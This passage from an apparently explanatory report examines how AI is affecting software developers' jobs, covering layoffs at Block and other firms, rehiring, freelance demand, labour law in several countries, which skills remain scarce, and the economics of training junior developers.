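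The count can also be too low, because employers can cut jobs over AI without saying so. Challenger also has a separate category, "Technological Updates", that may include some AI cuts. In the first nine months of 2025 that category held 20,219 cuts, compared with 17,375 explicitly blamed on AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025). The count also leaves out contractors whom a firm doesn't call back, and the unfilled posts that seem to account for most of the job loss among young developers.

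### Block

The clearest large case is Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. Dorsey said the business was strong and that AI tools let smaller teams do more. In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), finance chief Amrita Ahuja said engineers had been getting 40 per cent more code into production since September, and that a risk model that used to take three months to build had taken a fraction of that time.

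A 40 per cent gain in output per engineer wouldn't make up for a 40 per cent cut in staff. With that gain, 71 engineers can do what 100 did, which allows a cut of 29 per cent. For 60 to do the work of 100, each must produce 67 per cent more. Block also cut many people who weren't engineers, and it gave no comparable figure for them.

Ahuja's other evidence was gross profit per employee, which was about $1 million in 2025 and projected to reach $2 million in 2026. Most of that increase comes from dividing by fewer employees, which would raise the ratio whatever the reason for the cut. Block now forecasts gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026, or $2.1 million per person with 6,000 employees. With 10,000 employees, the same gross profit would be about $1.26 million per person.

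Block had other possible reasons for the cuts. Its staff had grown from a few thousand in 2019 to about 13,000, and Dorsey admitted over-hiring during the pandemic but denied that this fully explained them. Mason, in *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet*, also points to a lagging share price and a restructuring under way since 2024. Three weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to a tenth of the staff were at risk in an efficiency drive. The company's stock market filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha (2026), describes the purpose as aligning its organisational structure with its "operating model and strategic priorities". The shares rose by almost 20 per cent. Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reports suspicions that Block used AI to justify ordinary cost-cutting.

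Block hardly hired anyone back. *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (Business Today, 2026) reports about four rehires, one of whom had heard from management that the dismissal was a "clerical error". In August Dorsey told investors that products were shipping faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*), and third-quarter gross profit rose by 22 per cent. The company could therefore do without these people, at least for eight months, but this fits both accounts, because it would also be true if Block had simply employed too many.

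Dorsey had defended making one deep cut, arguing that repeated rounds destroy trust. On 4 November, the day after raising its profit forecast, Block cut jobs again, this time in customer and risk operations and in training content. The notice to staff referred to "better tools" for routine tasks and didn't mention AI, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Surviving the first round evidently gave workers little job security. Working on AI didn't guarantee protection either. Fortune (2026) describes someone who joined Block to build AI and lost the job weeks later.

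### Cutting engineers to pay for AI

Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking projects, cut about 1,600 jobs in March 2026, a tenth of its staff. More than half of the jobs were in software research and development. The company said it wanted the money for AI and for sales to large companies. Mike Cannon-Brookes, the chief executive, said AI wasn't simply replacing people but did change how many people the company needed and what skills they should have. Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value in a year, partly because investors feared that AI would let customers build such software themselves.

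The following month Snap, the company behind Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs, 16 per cent of its workforce. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, credited AI with reducing repetitive work, but an activist investor had also been pressing Snap to cut costs. No one can separate the two motives in either case from the public record. The motive makes little difference to an engineer on the day of the layoff, but it matters later because a company that cut engineers to fund something else still has their work to do, and may need to hire again when it has more money to spend.

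### Do companies hire people back?

Some employers reverse AI-related job cuts. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes two well-known cases. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025 after its chief executive conceded that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Ford said in June that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. Neither case involved programmers, and Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common such reversals are.

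The surveys on this question are not much help. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports a survey of 2,036 workers in the United States and Britain by SHL, which sells tests for recruiters. Nearly one in five of the Americans said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back, which would be over 30 million people nationwide. But American employers have blamed AI for only 214,218 announced job cuts since Challenger began tracking it in 2023. Even a very incomplete count couldn't be 150 times too low, so many respondents must have understood the question more loosely than SHL did.

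TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites studies in which about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted it. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester estimates 55 per cent of employers regret these layoffs, and expects half of the layoffs to be quietly reversed using staff abroad or on lower pay. If Forrester is right, dismissed workers may gain nothing when a company finds that it still needs their work done.

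### Contracts that lapse and orders that stop

Firms often cut contractors first, because letting a contract run out requires no severance and draws no publicity. Duolingo, the language-learning company, cut about a tenth of its contractors around the start of 2024 and said AI was part of the reason. In April 2025 its chief executive told staff it would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Most of that work was writing and translation. There are no public data on how many contract programmers have lost work this way.

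Freelance platforms keep better records, because each order is a posting with a date, a category and a price. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), the most relevant study for programmers, uses nearly 1.4 million postings on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023. It compares work that ChatGPT could plausibly do, mainly writing and coding, with work it couldn't, such as video editing and office tasks. If postings for both kinds of work followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release, the gap that opened afterwards is a reasonable estimate of its effect. Within eight months of the release, postings for the work ChatGPT could plausibly do fell by 21 per cent relative to the rest. The fall was about 30 per cent for writing and about 21 per cent for software, website and app development.

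The fall is large for a tool that couldn't yet run its own code. The technology slump of 2022 and 2023 may explain some of it, since the slump would have reduced orders for apps more than orders for video editing. The study also includes data and office management in its comparison group, so it can't show what happened to freelancers who do simple data work.

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), by Teutloff and colleagues, divides postings into 116 narrower groups and shows more mixed results for technical work. Demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent relative to its earlier trend, most steeply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. Even in the growing fields, demand for novices fell, much as it has in permanent jobs.

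The data in both studies end before coding agents came into use. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), by Stevens of the expense-management company Ramp, uses payments by American firms, rather than postings, up to the third quarter of 2025. Firms that had relied most on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release adopted AI faster and cut their freelance spending more. Among the heaviest users of these marketplaces, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by only about three cents of extra spending on AI.

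Those three cents probably didn't buy the same work, so the figure doesn't show that freelancers can't compete on price. Firms may have dropped some projects, given others to employees working with AI, or moved trusted freelancers off the platforms. The data also combine programming with design and writing.

A good reputation offers limited protection. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024) that Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations, chiefly writing and editing, got 2 per cent fewer jobs and earned 5 per cent less a month after ChatGPT appeared. Those with higher ratings did no better than the rest and may have done worse.

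### India's IT services firms

Companies in the United States and Europe also buy programming in bulk from large Indian firms, which employ engineers and assign them to clients. A bank might pay for 100 engineers to maintain its systems for five years. At renewal, it can cite AI and ask for the same service for the price of 80 engineers. The bank dismisses nobody, but the Indian firm has to find other projects for 20 people.

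Hiring at these firms has changed. For example, the largest, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), gave these net changes in staff in its quarterly reports.

| Period | Change in TCS staff |
|---|---|
| Year to March 2022 | +103,546 |
| Year to March 2023 | +22,600 |
| Year to March 2024 | −13,249 |
| Year to March 2025 | +6,433 |
| April to December 2025 | −25,816 |

Hiring collapsed in the year to March 2023, mostly before ChatGPT was released, as it did in the United States. The large drop in 2025 includes a plan by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) to dismiss about 12,000 people, or 2 per cent of its staff, mainly in middle and senior grades. The chief executive, K. Krithivasan, attributed the dismissals to a skills mismatch, not to productivity gains from AI. TCS had also recently limited the time an employee could spend between projects to 35 working days a year, so an engineer there can now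 be at risk simply because a client's contract shrank.

Infosys, a close competitor with access to the same AI tools, grew by more than 13,000 people over the same nine months of 2025 and planned to recruit 20,000 graduates that financial year. AI may well be reducing the work per contract at both companies, but it clearly doesn't determine headcount on its own. The scale of recruitment matters most for beginners in India, and 20,000 places at Infosys fall far short of the intake of 2021 and 2022.

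### What the law requires in the United States

American law mostly protects laid-off workers by requiring advance notice. Under the federal WARN Act, an employer with at least 100 full-time workers must give 60 days' notice before closing a site where 50 or more people lose their jobs. It must give the same notice before dismissing 500 or more people at a site, or 50 or more if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. An employer that doesn't give notice can owe workers up to 60 days' back pay and benefits. A company that dismisses only its three data analysts owes them no notice under this law, and no federal law requires severance pay.

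Severance therefore depends on the employer. In February, Block offered 20 weeks' base pay plus a week for each year of service, and six months of health cover. In November it offered at least seven weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, up to 90 days on the payroll without working, and three months of health cover. For someone with five years' service on the median developer's pay of $135,980, the severance pay alone would be about $65,000 under the February terms and at least $31,000 under the November terms.

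New York's version of the notice law is stricter, requiring 90 days' notice and covering employers with as few as 50 employees. Since March 2025, its form has also required employers to state whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since then and that none had ticked the box. Over roughly the same period, employers across the country publicly blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts. Companies may treat an official form, which could later matter in court or to a regulator, differently from a letter to shareholders. It is also possible, though less likely, that few of those cuts fell in New York.

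The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large companies report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they dismissed because of AI, how many jobs they left unfilled for that reason, and how many people they hired or retrained. The figures on unfilled jobs would be the most useful, since nobody counts those jobs now. But the bill relies on employers to judge their own motives, as New York does, and it wouldn't stop any dismissal.

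### Consultation in Europe and the Chinese rulings

A 1998 European Union directive requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives in good time, aiming to agree on ways to avoid or soften the cuts. Employers must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally can't take effect until 30 days after that notice. Depending on how a country applies the directive, the rules start at 10 dismissals within 30 days in a workplace of 21 to 99 workers, or at 20 within 90 days in a workplace of any size.

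In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, can usually force an employer making large cuts to agree a social plan with compensation. It can also call in an expert to assess an AI system. In France, the labour code allows employers to dismiss workers on economic grounds because of technological change, but they must first try to retrain the person and find them another post. A French firm can therefore replace an analyst with software if it has no other suitable post for them.

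Chinese tribunals have been less accepting of the same argument. An employer in China may dismiss someone when the "objective circumstances" behind the contract have changed so much that it cannot be carried out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. In December 2025 the Beijing authorities published a case as a model for other disputes. It involved a man who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work. The arbitrators ruled that the dismissal was unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an outside event like a relocation forced by the state.

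A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in 2026 for a worker named Zhou, who checked the quality of an AI model's answers. The company said AI could now do the checking and offered Zhou another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. Zhou refused, and the company dismissed Zhou. The judges held that AI taking over the work wasn't a lawful ground for dismissal and that a job with such a large pay cut wasn't a reasonable alternative.

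These rulings mostly make it more expensive to replace people with AI in China, although headlines suggested that the country had banned it. Ordinary severance there is a month's pay for each year of service, and unlawful dismissal doubles it, so someone with five years' service would get ten months' pay instead of five. The law separately allows larger layoffs after "major technological innovation", as long as the employer has first tried to change people's contracts, consulted the union or staff, and reported its plan to the labour office. Chinese courts aren't bound by precedent as English ones are, but lower tribunals pay attention to published model cases.

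None of these protections helps graduates who can't get hired. Rules that make dismissal slow or expensive can also make employers more cautious about hiring, so the same law may protect a 40-year-old developer and make it slightly harder for a 23-year-old to find a job.

### What people earn after losing a job

Losing a job usually costs workers far more than the wages they miss while unemployed. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow long-serving workers who left struggling firms in the early 1980s. Several years later, these workers were still earning about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have.

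*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Davis and von Wachter, adds up the earnings men lost over the twenty years after a mass layoff ended a job they had held for at least three years. In present value, the average man lost 1.4 years of his former earnings if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. At the median developer's pay, those losses would be about $190,000 and $381,000. American unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which would point to the lower figure. But the market for developers matters more to a dismissed developer than the national rate, and experienced posts have become harder to get even though their number has held up.

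These workers lost their jobs decades ago, many of them in manufacturing, so programmers may do better. But *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, which it measures by how the skills in job advertisements changed in each occupation. People lose a job, find that new openings in their occupation require skills they don't have, and move to a lower-paid occupation where they can still use their old skills. For developers, working with coding agents could be one of those missing skills, since people who keep their jobs learn it at work.

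Retraining helps somewhat. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman and colleagues, uses records of 1.6 million periods of participation in American government training programmes from 2012 to 2023. Trainees from occupations exposed to AI raised their earnings compared with similar people who only had help with their job search, but they gained about a quarter less than trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. These results are weak evidence on whether a dismissed programmer should take a course in machine learning, because most people in the programmes earned much less than a software developer and nearly all of them trained before coding agents existed.

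## Which skills stay scarce as models improve?

A programmer who retrains after losing a job is betting that employers will still pay for the new skill in a few years. Whether they will depends more on which part of the work AI does, the easy or the hard, than on how much of it AI does.

### Two kinds of clerk

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with two American office jobs that computers changed greatly. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked and recorded stock and worked out prices. Both jobs were full of routine tasks that software could do, yet their pay moved in opposite directions. The pay figures below are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

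| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks, pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks, pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic and left clerks with the unexplained discrepancies. Fewer people could do that work full-time, and those who could were paid more. In warehouses, scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing, which had required training. Almost anyone could do the counting and shelving that remained, so employers could fill many more posts at lower pay.

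The theory behind this assumes that people can do every task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it, and that whoever holds a job must do all of its tasks that machines don't. Suppose a job has three tasks with difficulties of 2, 4 and 9. If a machine takes over the hardest, anyone at level 4 can now apply. If it takes over the two easier ones, the average difficulty of the remaining work rises from 5 to 9, and someone who can barely do the hard task has no easier work left in the job.

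Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations, measuring the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by about 18 per cent and employment fell. The number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because businesses need only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it gets. Autor and Thompson exclude this explanation by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1 in their model, but they accept that it is plausible.

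### Which clerk does a programmer resemble?

Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the answer depends on seniority. Routine debugging and looking up syntax are the easy part of a senior engineer's job, so automating them should leave harder and better-paid work. Writing code that runs was the expert part of a junior engineer's job, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall. They think employment may rise as people come in who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

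The prediction for seniors looks right so far. Duprey (2026), in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs*, cites Indeed figures showing that advertised pay for senior posts has risen 45 per cent since 2021 in the occupations most exposed to AI, against 28 per cent for senior posts elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, reports that senior developers' pay jumped over four years while advertisements for beginners fell 27 per cent.

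The evidence on juniors is harder to reconcile with the theory. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) found that starting pay for juniors fell by 6.3 per cent at firms exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed firms, while senior pay held steady or rose. Autor and Thompson would expect this pattern. But the study covers all kinds of work, and a statistical model fills in much of the pay data. The Stanford payroll records, which contain actual salaries, show hardly any change in pay.

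Employment of young developers has fallen, which the theory doesn't predict. Some of the expected newcomers may have other job titles, since an accountant who builds a tool with an agent is still an accountant. The theory also treats each job's tasks as fixed. If a firm gives a junior developer's coding to a senior colleague's agent, the junior's job is absorbed into the senior's instead of becoming easier and open to more people.

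PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) applies the same theory to more than a billion job advertisements and puts all software developers among the "democratised" jobs, where AI takes over the harder tasks. Advertised pay in these jobs has grown by 26 per cent since 2021, against 37 per cent in jobs where AI takes over the easier tasks. The number of advertisements has also grown more slowly, the reverse of Autor and Thompson's result for employment. PwC says spreadsheets took over the hard part of accounting clerks' work, but Autor and Thompson disagree about which part was hard. This disagreement suggests that a single label for all software developers isn't very useful.

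### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some of what practitioners know is codified, like the syntax of a programming language, and some is tacit, like how to sense that a client hasn't described the real problem. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell".

Tacit knowledge used to be safe from automation because programmers had to spell out every step for a computer. Models learn from examples instead, as people do, and Autor and Thompson think AI has arguably overcome that limit. Few programmers could define tidy code, for instance, but models have learned a good deal about it from millions of public projects.

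So tacit knowledge stays scarce only if it is also missing from the data that models learn from or can look up, or if nobody can quickly tell a good attempt from a bad one. Most of the skills that people recommend to worried programmers and data scientists meet this condition only in part.

### Framing the problem and designing the system

Employers do seem to want more of these skills, including from beginners. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) studied American advertisements for software developers before and after ChatGPT's release. For each skill, they calculated the share of advertisements asking for it that were for junior posts, and compared that with the previous year's trend. In November 2023, juniors made up 16.7 per cent of the advertisements that asked for problem solving, against an expected 13.1 per cent.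 The junior share also rose for attention to detail. It rose most for interpersonal communication, but the trend predicted a junior share of zero for that skill, so the size of the rise means little.

Any employer can list "problem solving" in a job advertisement, but the listing doesn't show how much they would pay for it. The closest measure is the pay of the senior people who do most of the framing and design. Employment figures also suggest that design skills remain scarce. IntuitionLabs (2026), citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that employment of American computer programmers, who mainly turn designs into code, fell by 27.5 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while employment of software developers fell by 0.3 per cent. Some of the difference may be due to employers changing job titles.

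PwC's figures are more encouraging for beginners. In the occupations most exposed to AI, entry-level jobs that now ask for traditionally senior skills, such as managing stakeholders, grew by 35 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while other entry-level jobs shrank by 10 per cent. But PwC counts a job as "seniorised" only when enough advertisements mention such skills, and an occupation with a growing number of advertisements will reach that threshold more easily. The 35 per cent growth may therefore reflect how PwC classifies jobs as much as demand for senior skills.

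Models are getting better at framing and design, though more slowly than at coding, as METR's exercise in designing evaluations suggests. Design is also slow to score, since a badly planned database may cause no trouble for two years, so it is poorly suited to training that relies on quick feedback. Still, Wang and colleagues found that, across the economy, LLMs could speed up a larger share of tasks in senior jobs than in junior ones. The tools can evidently help with senior work, even if employers still want a person to direct them.

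### Checking what the model produced

The need to check AI-generated code is easy to document. The Global Recruiter's *Tech “Job-pocalypse” Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026) summarises a survey of British firms by CodeYourFuture, a charity that trains developers. Seventy-one per cent said AI was writing code faster than their teams could understand it. Twenty-seven per cent had found a security hole caused directly by AI-generated code, and 21 per cent had suffered an outage or system failure. Engineers were spending 45 per cent of their time on maintenance and debugging. CodeYourFuture has an interest in demand for developers, but its findings are consistent with what companies with much better data have seen.

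Software may do much of the checking instead of people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, it took over much of the reviewing. Models should keep improving at running tests, looking for known security flaws and enforcing a house style, because the results of these tasks can be checked.

People will still be needed to notice when a result is wrong even though every test has passed. This skill may stay scarce longer in data analysis than in programming, because mistakes such as data leakage can pass every automatic check. It takes experience, so a displaced programmer couldn't learn checking as a separate trade in three months.

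### Knowing the business and its clients

Employers used to ask some beginners for business knowledge but now look for it mainly in experienced people. In Westby and colleagues' data, junior roles accounted for 15 per cent of the software advertisements that asked for knowledge of business processes in late 2023, about half the share the earlier trend implied. That trend was projected from only one year, and junior advertisements were falling generally, but the drop is large.

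Models can acquire the written part of this knowledge very easily, as the SynthCorp simulations showed. An analyst at the broadband company who writes down exactly what counts as a lost customer helps the firm and makes the next query easier for an agent. The analyst keeps an advantage in knowing what nobody writes down, such as the director's promise to the board. Similarly, in science, models are trained on a lot of textbook biology, but they have no information about the freezer failure that spoiled one laboratory's samples in March unless somebody recorded it.

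Working directly with clients is one of the few areas where job advertisements have clearly boomed. LinkUp, which tracks job listings, counted about 300 American openings for forward-deployed engineers a year ago and more than 5,000 now. These engineers deploy AI across an organisation, which requires learning how its staff actually work. The openings are still less than 0.1 per cent of the country's 7 to 8 million listings, so they can't absorb many of the people who would have gone into ordinary programming.

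PwC reports that the tasks added since 2022 to the occupations most exposed to AI depend far more on qualities such as empathy and presence than those added to the least exposed ones. PwC's index is based on the assumption that such qualities are hard to automate, so it can show that work is moving toward them but not that this work is safe. Little is known about how well a model would handle a client who keeps changing the brief, since METR's tasks don't test this.

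### Answering for the result

Responsibility differs from the other skills that might stay scarce because a model could do the whole task well and still not be responsible for it. If a payroll system underpays 4,000 nurses, the hospital can discipline the engineer who approved the change but not the software. An employer that wants someone to answer for the work therefore has to employ a person.

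Taking responsibility for code may not require many people, though. Suppose a hospital has five engineers who each write and answer for their own code. If agents do the writing and one engineer can honestly vouch for all of it, the hospital still has a responsible human and needs four fewer engineers. The number it needs depends on how much code one person can understand well enough to defend. The British survey suggests that many teams already produce more than their engineers can understand that well, which is a reason for them to keep more people or slow down. Some will probably approve code that nobody has understood instead.

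No published pay figure separates responsibility from the experience that usually comes with it. Employers pay senior engineers more for both at once.

### Skill with AI tools

Of the skills that might stay scarce, AI skills have the most pay data, but the headline figures exaggerate their value. PwC puts the average premium for advertised jobs that require AI skills at 62 per cent, but doesn't adjust for education, experience or location. *AI Skills Salary Premium*, from the careers platform NextChapter, reports that in early December the median advertised pay was $195,000 in American postings that asked for an AI skill and $133,000 in postings that never mentioned AI, a gap of 47 per cent. The gap shrinks to 20 per cent among postings with the same function, level and industry. Part of the remaining gap may exist because employers that ask for AI skills pay well for all jobs.

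Indeed's economists studied whether jobs exposed to AI pay more. According to Duprey, they estimated a premium of about 5.7 per cent since ChatGPT's release, which fell to 2.4 per cent once they controlled for seniority. Duprey takes this to mean that employers are paying for experience in directing AI, but the controls show only that they are paying for experience in general.

In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 72 per cent of employers said they would offer recruits more for AI skills (Burleigh, 2026, *Despite fears AI will kill jobs, 72% of bosses say they’ll actually*). *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that the extra money comes mostly through bonuses and performance pools, not higher salary bands. A firm can stop a bonus far more easily than it can cut a salary, so this premium may not last.

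The ability to use AI tools is spreading so fast that it may soon earn no extra pay. Nearly half of American job postings in data and analytics mentioned AI in January, according to the summary in JobRipper's *January 2026 US Labor Market Update* (2026), though only 5.4 per cent of all postings did at the end of April, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026). Once most data jobs expect it, directing an agent becomes an ordinary requirement, like using a spreadsheet. Better models also need less skilful instructions, so part of what people learn about prompting today will be useless when the next model arrives.

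The other skill is building AI systems. It takes years to learn and pays well, but it has been little help to beginners. Westby and colleagues found that junior software postings asking for AI or machine-learning skills fell from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 two years later, while senior postings asking for them fell only from 4,338 to 3,934.

### How quickly technical skills age

Technical skills lost value quickly even before LLMs. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), David Deming and Kadeem Noray used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how fast each occupation's required skills changed. Graduates in computer science, engineering and business started with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it shrank rapidly as they got older. Deming and Noray estimated in an earlier draft that graduates in applied technical subjects lost more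 than half of their advantage within ten years. Many of these graduates moved out of the fastest-changing occupations as they gained experience.

Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. Suppose a developer starts with skills worth 100 and learns 8 more each year. If 5 per cent of the total becomes obsolete each year, the developer's skills are worth about 124 after ten years. If 10 per cent does, they are worth about 87, less than a new graduate's 100, even though the developer has worked just as hard.

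PwC's figures suggest that AI is speeding this up. Between 2019 and 2025, the skills that job advertisements asked for changed 2.2 times as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. On Deming and Noray's account, that should favour recent graduates, who have the newest skills, but employers currently prefer experienced people. This may be because knowledge of particular tools goes out of date quickly, while judgement about systems, clients and what tends to go wrong lasts longer, and AI has made knowledge of tools less valuable. Consistent with this, engineering leaders in the British survey ranked adaptability and willingness to learn above expertise in any particular programming language when they hired beginners.

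### Is every refuge temporary?

Any list like this one may go out of date, because it consists of things that models currently do badly. A 2021 list would have included writing a whole program, which models now do well, and code review may already be coming off the list.

In chess, the usual example, a human and a computer playing together beat either one alone for a while, until computers improved so much that the human added nothing. Autor and Thompson think customer service may now be going the same way, and they consider it a real possibility that human labour will lose all its scarcity value. On this view, moving from coding to system design would keep a programmer's skills scarce for only a few more years.

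Scarcity also depends on what people will accept from a machine. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but audiences still pay to watch humans. In medicine, the law limits who may diagnose a patient, so a model that diagnoses better than a doctor doesn't automatically take over the doctor's work. Autor and Thompson add that someone must decide which problems AI should solve and what it should aim for, which could make human judgement more valuable as AI spreads.

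The argument that people will insist on a human is weaker for programmers than for doctors. Customers rarely know or care who wrote the code in an app, and in most countries anyone may write software without a licence. Acceptance can also change quickly when a machine is cheap and its mistakes are tolerable, as it did with automated code review. Programmers and data scientists have more protection where mistakes are serious and somebody must justify the decision, as in medical devices or a bank's rules for refusing loans. Even there, it would be harder to insist on a person if a model had a long record of being right.

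Bad experiences with AI could lead some employers to pay more for human judgement for a while. In the British survey, 64 per cent of respondents expected a wave of "AI regret", with firms rehiring engineers because AI's output wasn't good enough. How long employers keep paying more depends on whether they want a person only because the models still fail, or would want one anyway.

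## How will people become experts if beginners' tasks are automated?

Employers still pay well for judgement, but most senior developers gained it through years of small fixes, tests and routine code. Firms now give much of that work to AI and have cut junior hiring. The future supply of senior developers depends on who pays for training and how much people learn while using AI.

### The old bargain

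Beginners in skilled occupations want knowledge worth far more than they can pay. Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018) explains this problem with a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Luis Rayo. A famous sushi chef might want millions of dollars to stop cooking and teach one novice. The novice doesn't have the money, and a promise to pay later is worth little, because a trained novice can open a restaurant and keep the earnings. So the novice works for the chef instead, doing tasks such as chopping vegetables. The chef profits for as long as the novice stays, so the chef teaches only fast enough to keep the novice from leaving.

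Software firms have a looser version of this bargain. A junior developer fixes minor bugs and writes tests for less than a senior's pay, and a senior reviews the code and explains what is wrong with it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study of a large American company in which young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away.

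### Why firms don't train people for their rivals

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay for skills that are as useful to other employers. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 of its senior developers' time teaching a junior developer, who is then worth $40,000 a year more to any employer. A rival can offer nearly all of that $40,000 as extra salary, because it has no training costs to recover. The first firm must match the offer or lose the developer, and either way it doesn't get its $50,000 back. It can afford the training only if the junior's work during the training is worth $50,000 more than the junior's pay.

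AI reduces that surplus. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm could bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. Once a model reviews the contracts, that income no longer covers the cost of teaching the lawyer.

A cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of senior developers. Suppose an industry has 100 seniors, and each year five leave and are replaced by five juniors hired six years earlier. If firms cut junior hiring by 40 per cent, the number of seniors stays at 100 for six years. After that, only three people a year replace the five who leave, and ten years later there are 80 seniors. Those seniors could probably charge more, unless AI had reduced the need for them, but no single firm would have gained by training extra juniors.

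### When the bargain survives AI

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens when AI can do some of the junior's work. Trainees have to learn more before they are useful, because they must outperform the AI, but a fully trained person produces more with AI than without it. Their "expertise leverage ratio" is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is sure to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

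A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained developer produces *X* a year, and both sides discount the future at a rate *r*. The firm keeps everything the trainee produces until training ends after *T* years. The trainee can leave at any time *t* and earn the value of what he or she can already do, *x*, and so will stay only if

x ≤ X × e^(−r(T − t))

The firm wants the trainee to be as productive as possible, so it teaches right up to this limit. Each year of the trainee's work is then worth X × e^(−rT) in today's money, and the firm's total gain is

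T × X × e^(−rT)

This is largest when *T* is 1/*r*. The trainee then starts at X/e, so a finished trainee produces *e* times as much as a new one. AI affects the arrangement only if it produces more than X/e on its own. The trainee then has to start at a higher level, which leaves the firm less to teach.

In the table, *r* is 25 per cent, and a trained developer's output before AI is 100.

| AI alone produces | Trained developer with AI produces | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain (100 before AI) |
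|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 6 | 4 years | 120 |
| 50 | 120 | 2.4 | 3.5 years | 119 |
| 90 | 120 | 1.33 | 1.2 years | 70 |
| 110 | 120 | 1.09 | 4 months | 26 |

In the second row, the firm still gains more than it did before AI although the ratio is below *e*, so training can continue below *e* even though the guarantee no longer holds. The gain disappears as AI approaches the trained developer's level. A real firm would stop training earlier, because these figures leave out the cost of the senior's time.

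According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a company could estimate its own ratio by comparing what highly trained people produce with AI to what AI produces alone. In software, AI can clearly do more alone than before, since agents can complete much longer tasks by themselves than a year ago. The growth in senior pay suggests that highly trained people with AI also produce more, but it is hard to say which is increasing faster.

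In my simplified version, the firm can also bring a graduate up to the AI's level on the first day. In practice, somebody has to train the graduate for months or years, and the training takes longer as models improve.

### Learning from weaker mentors

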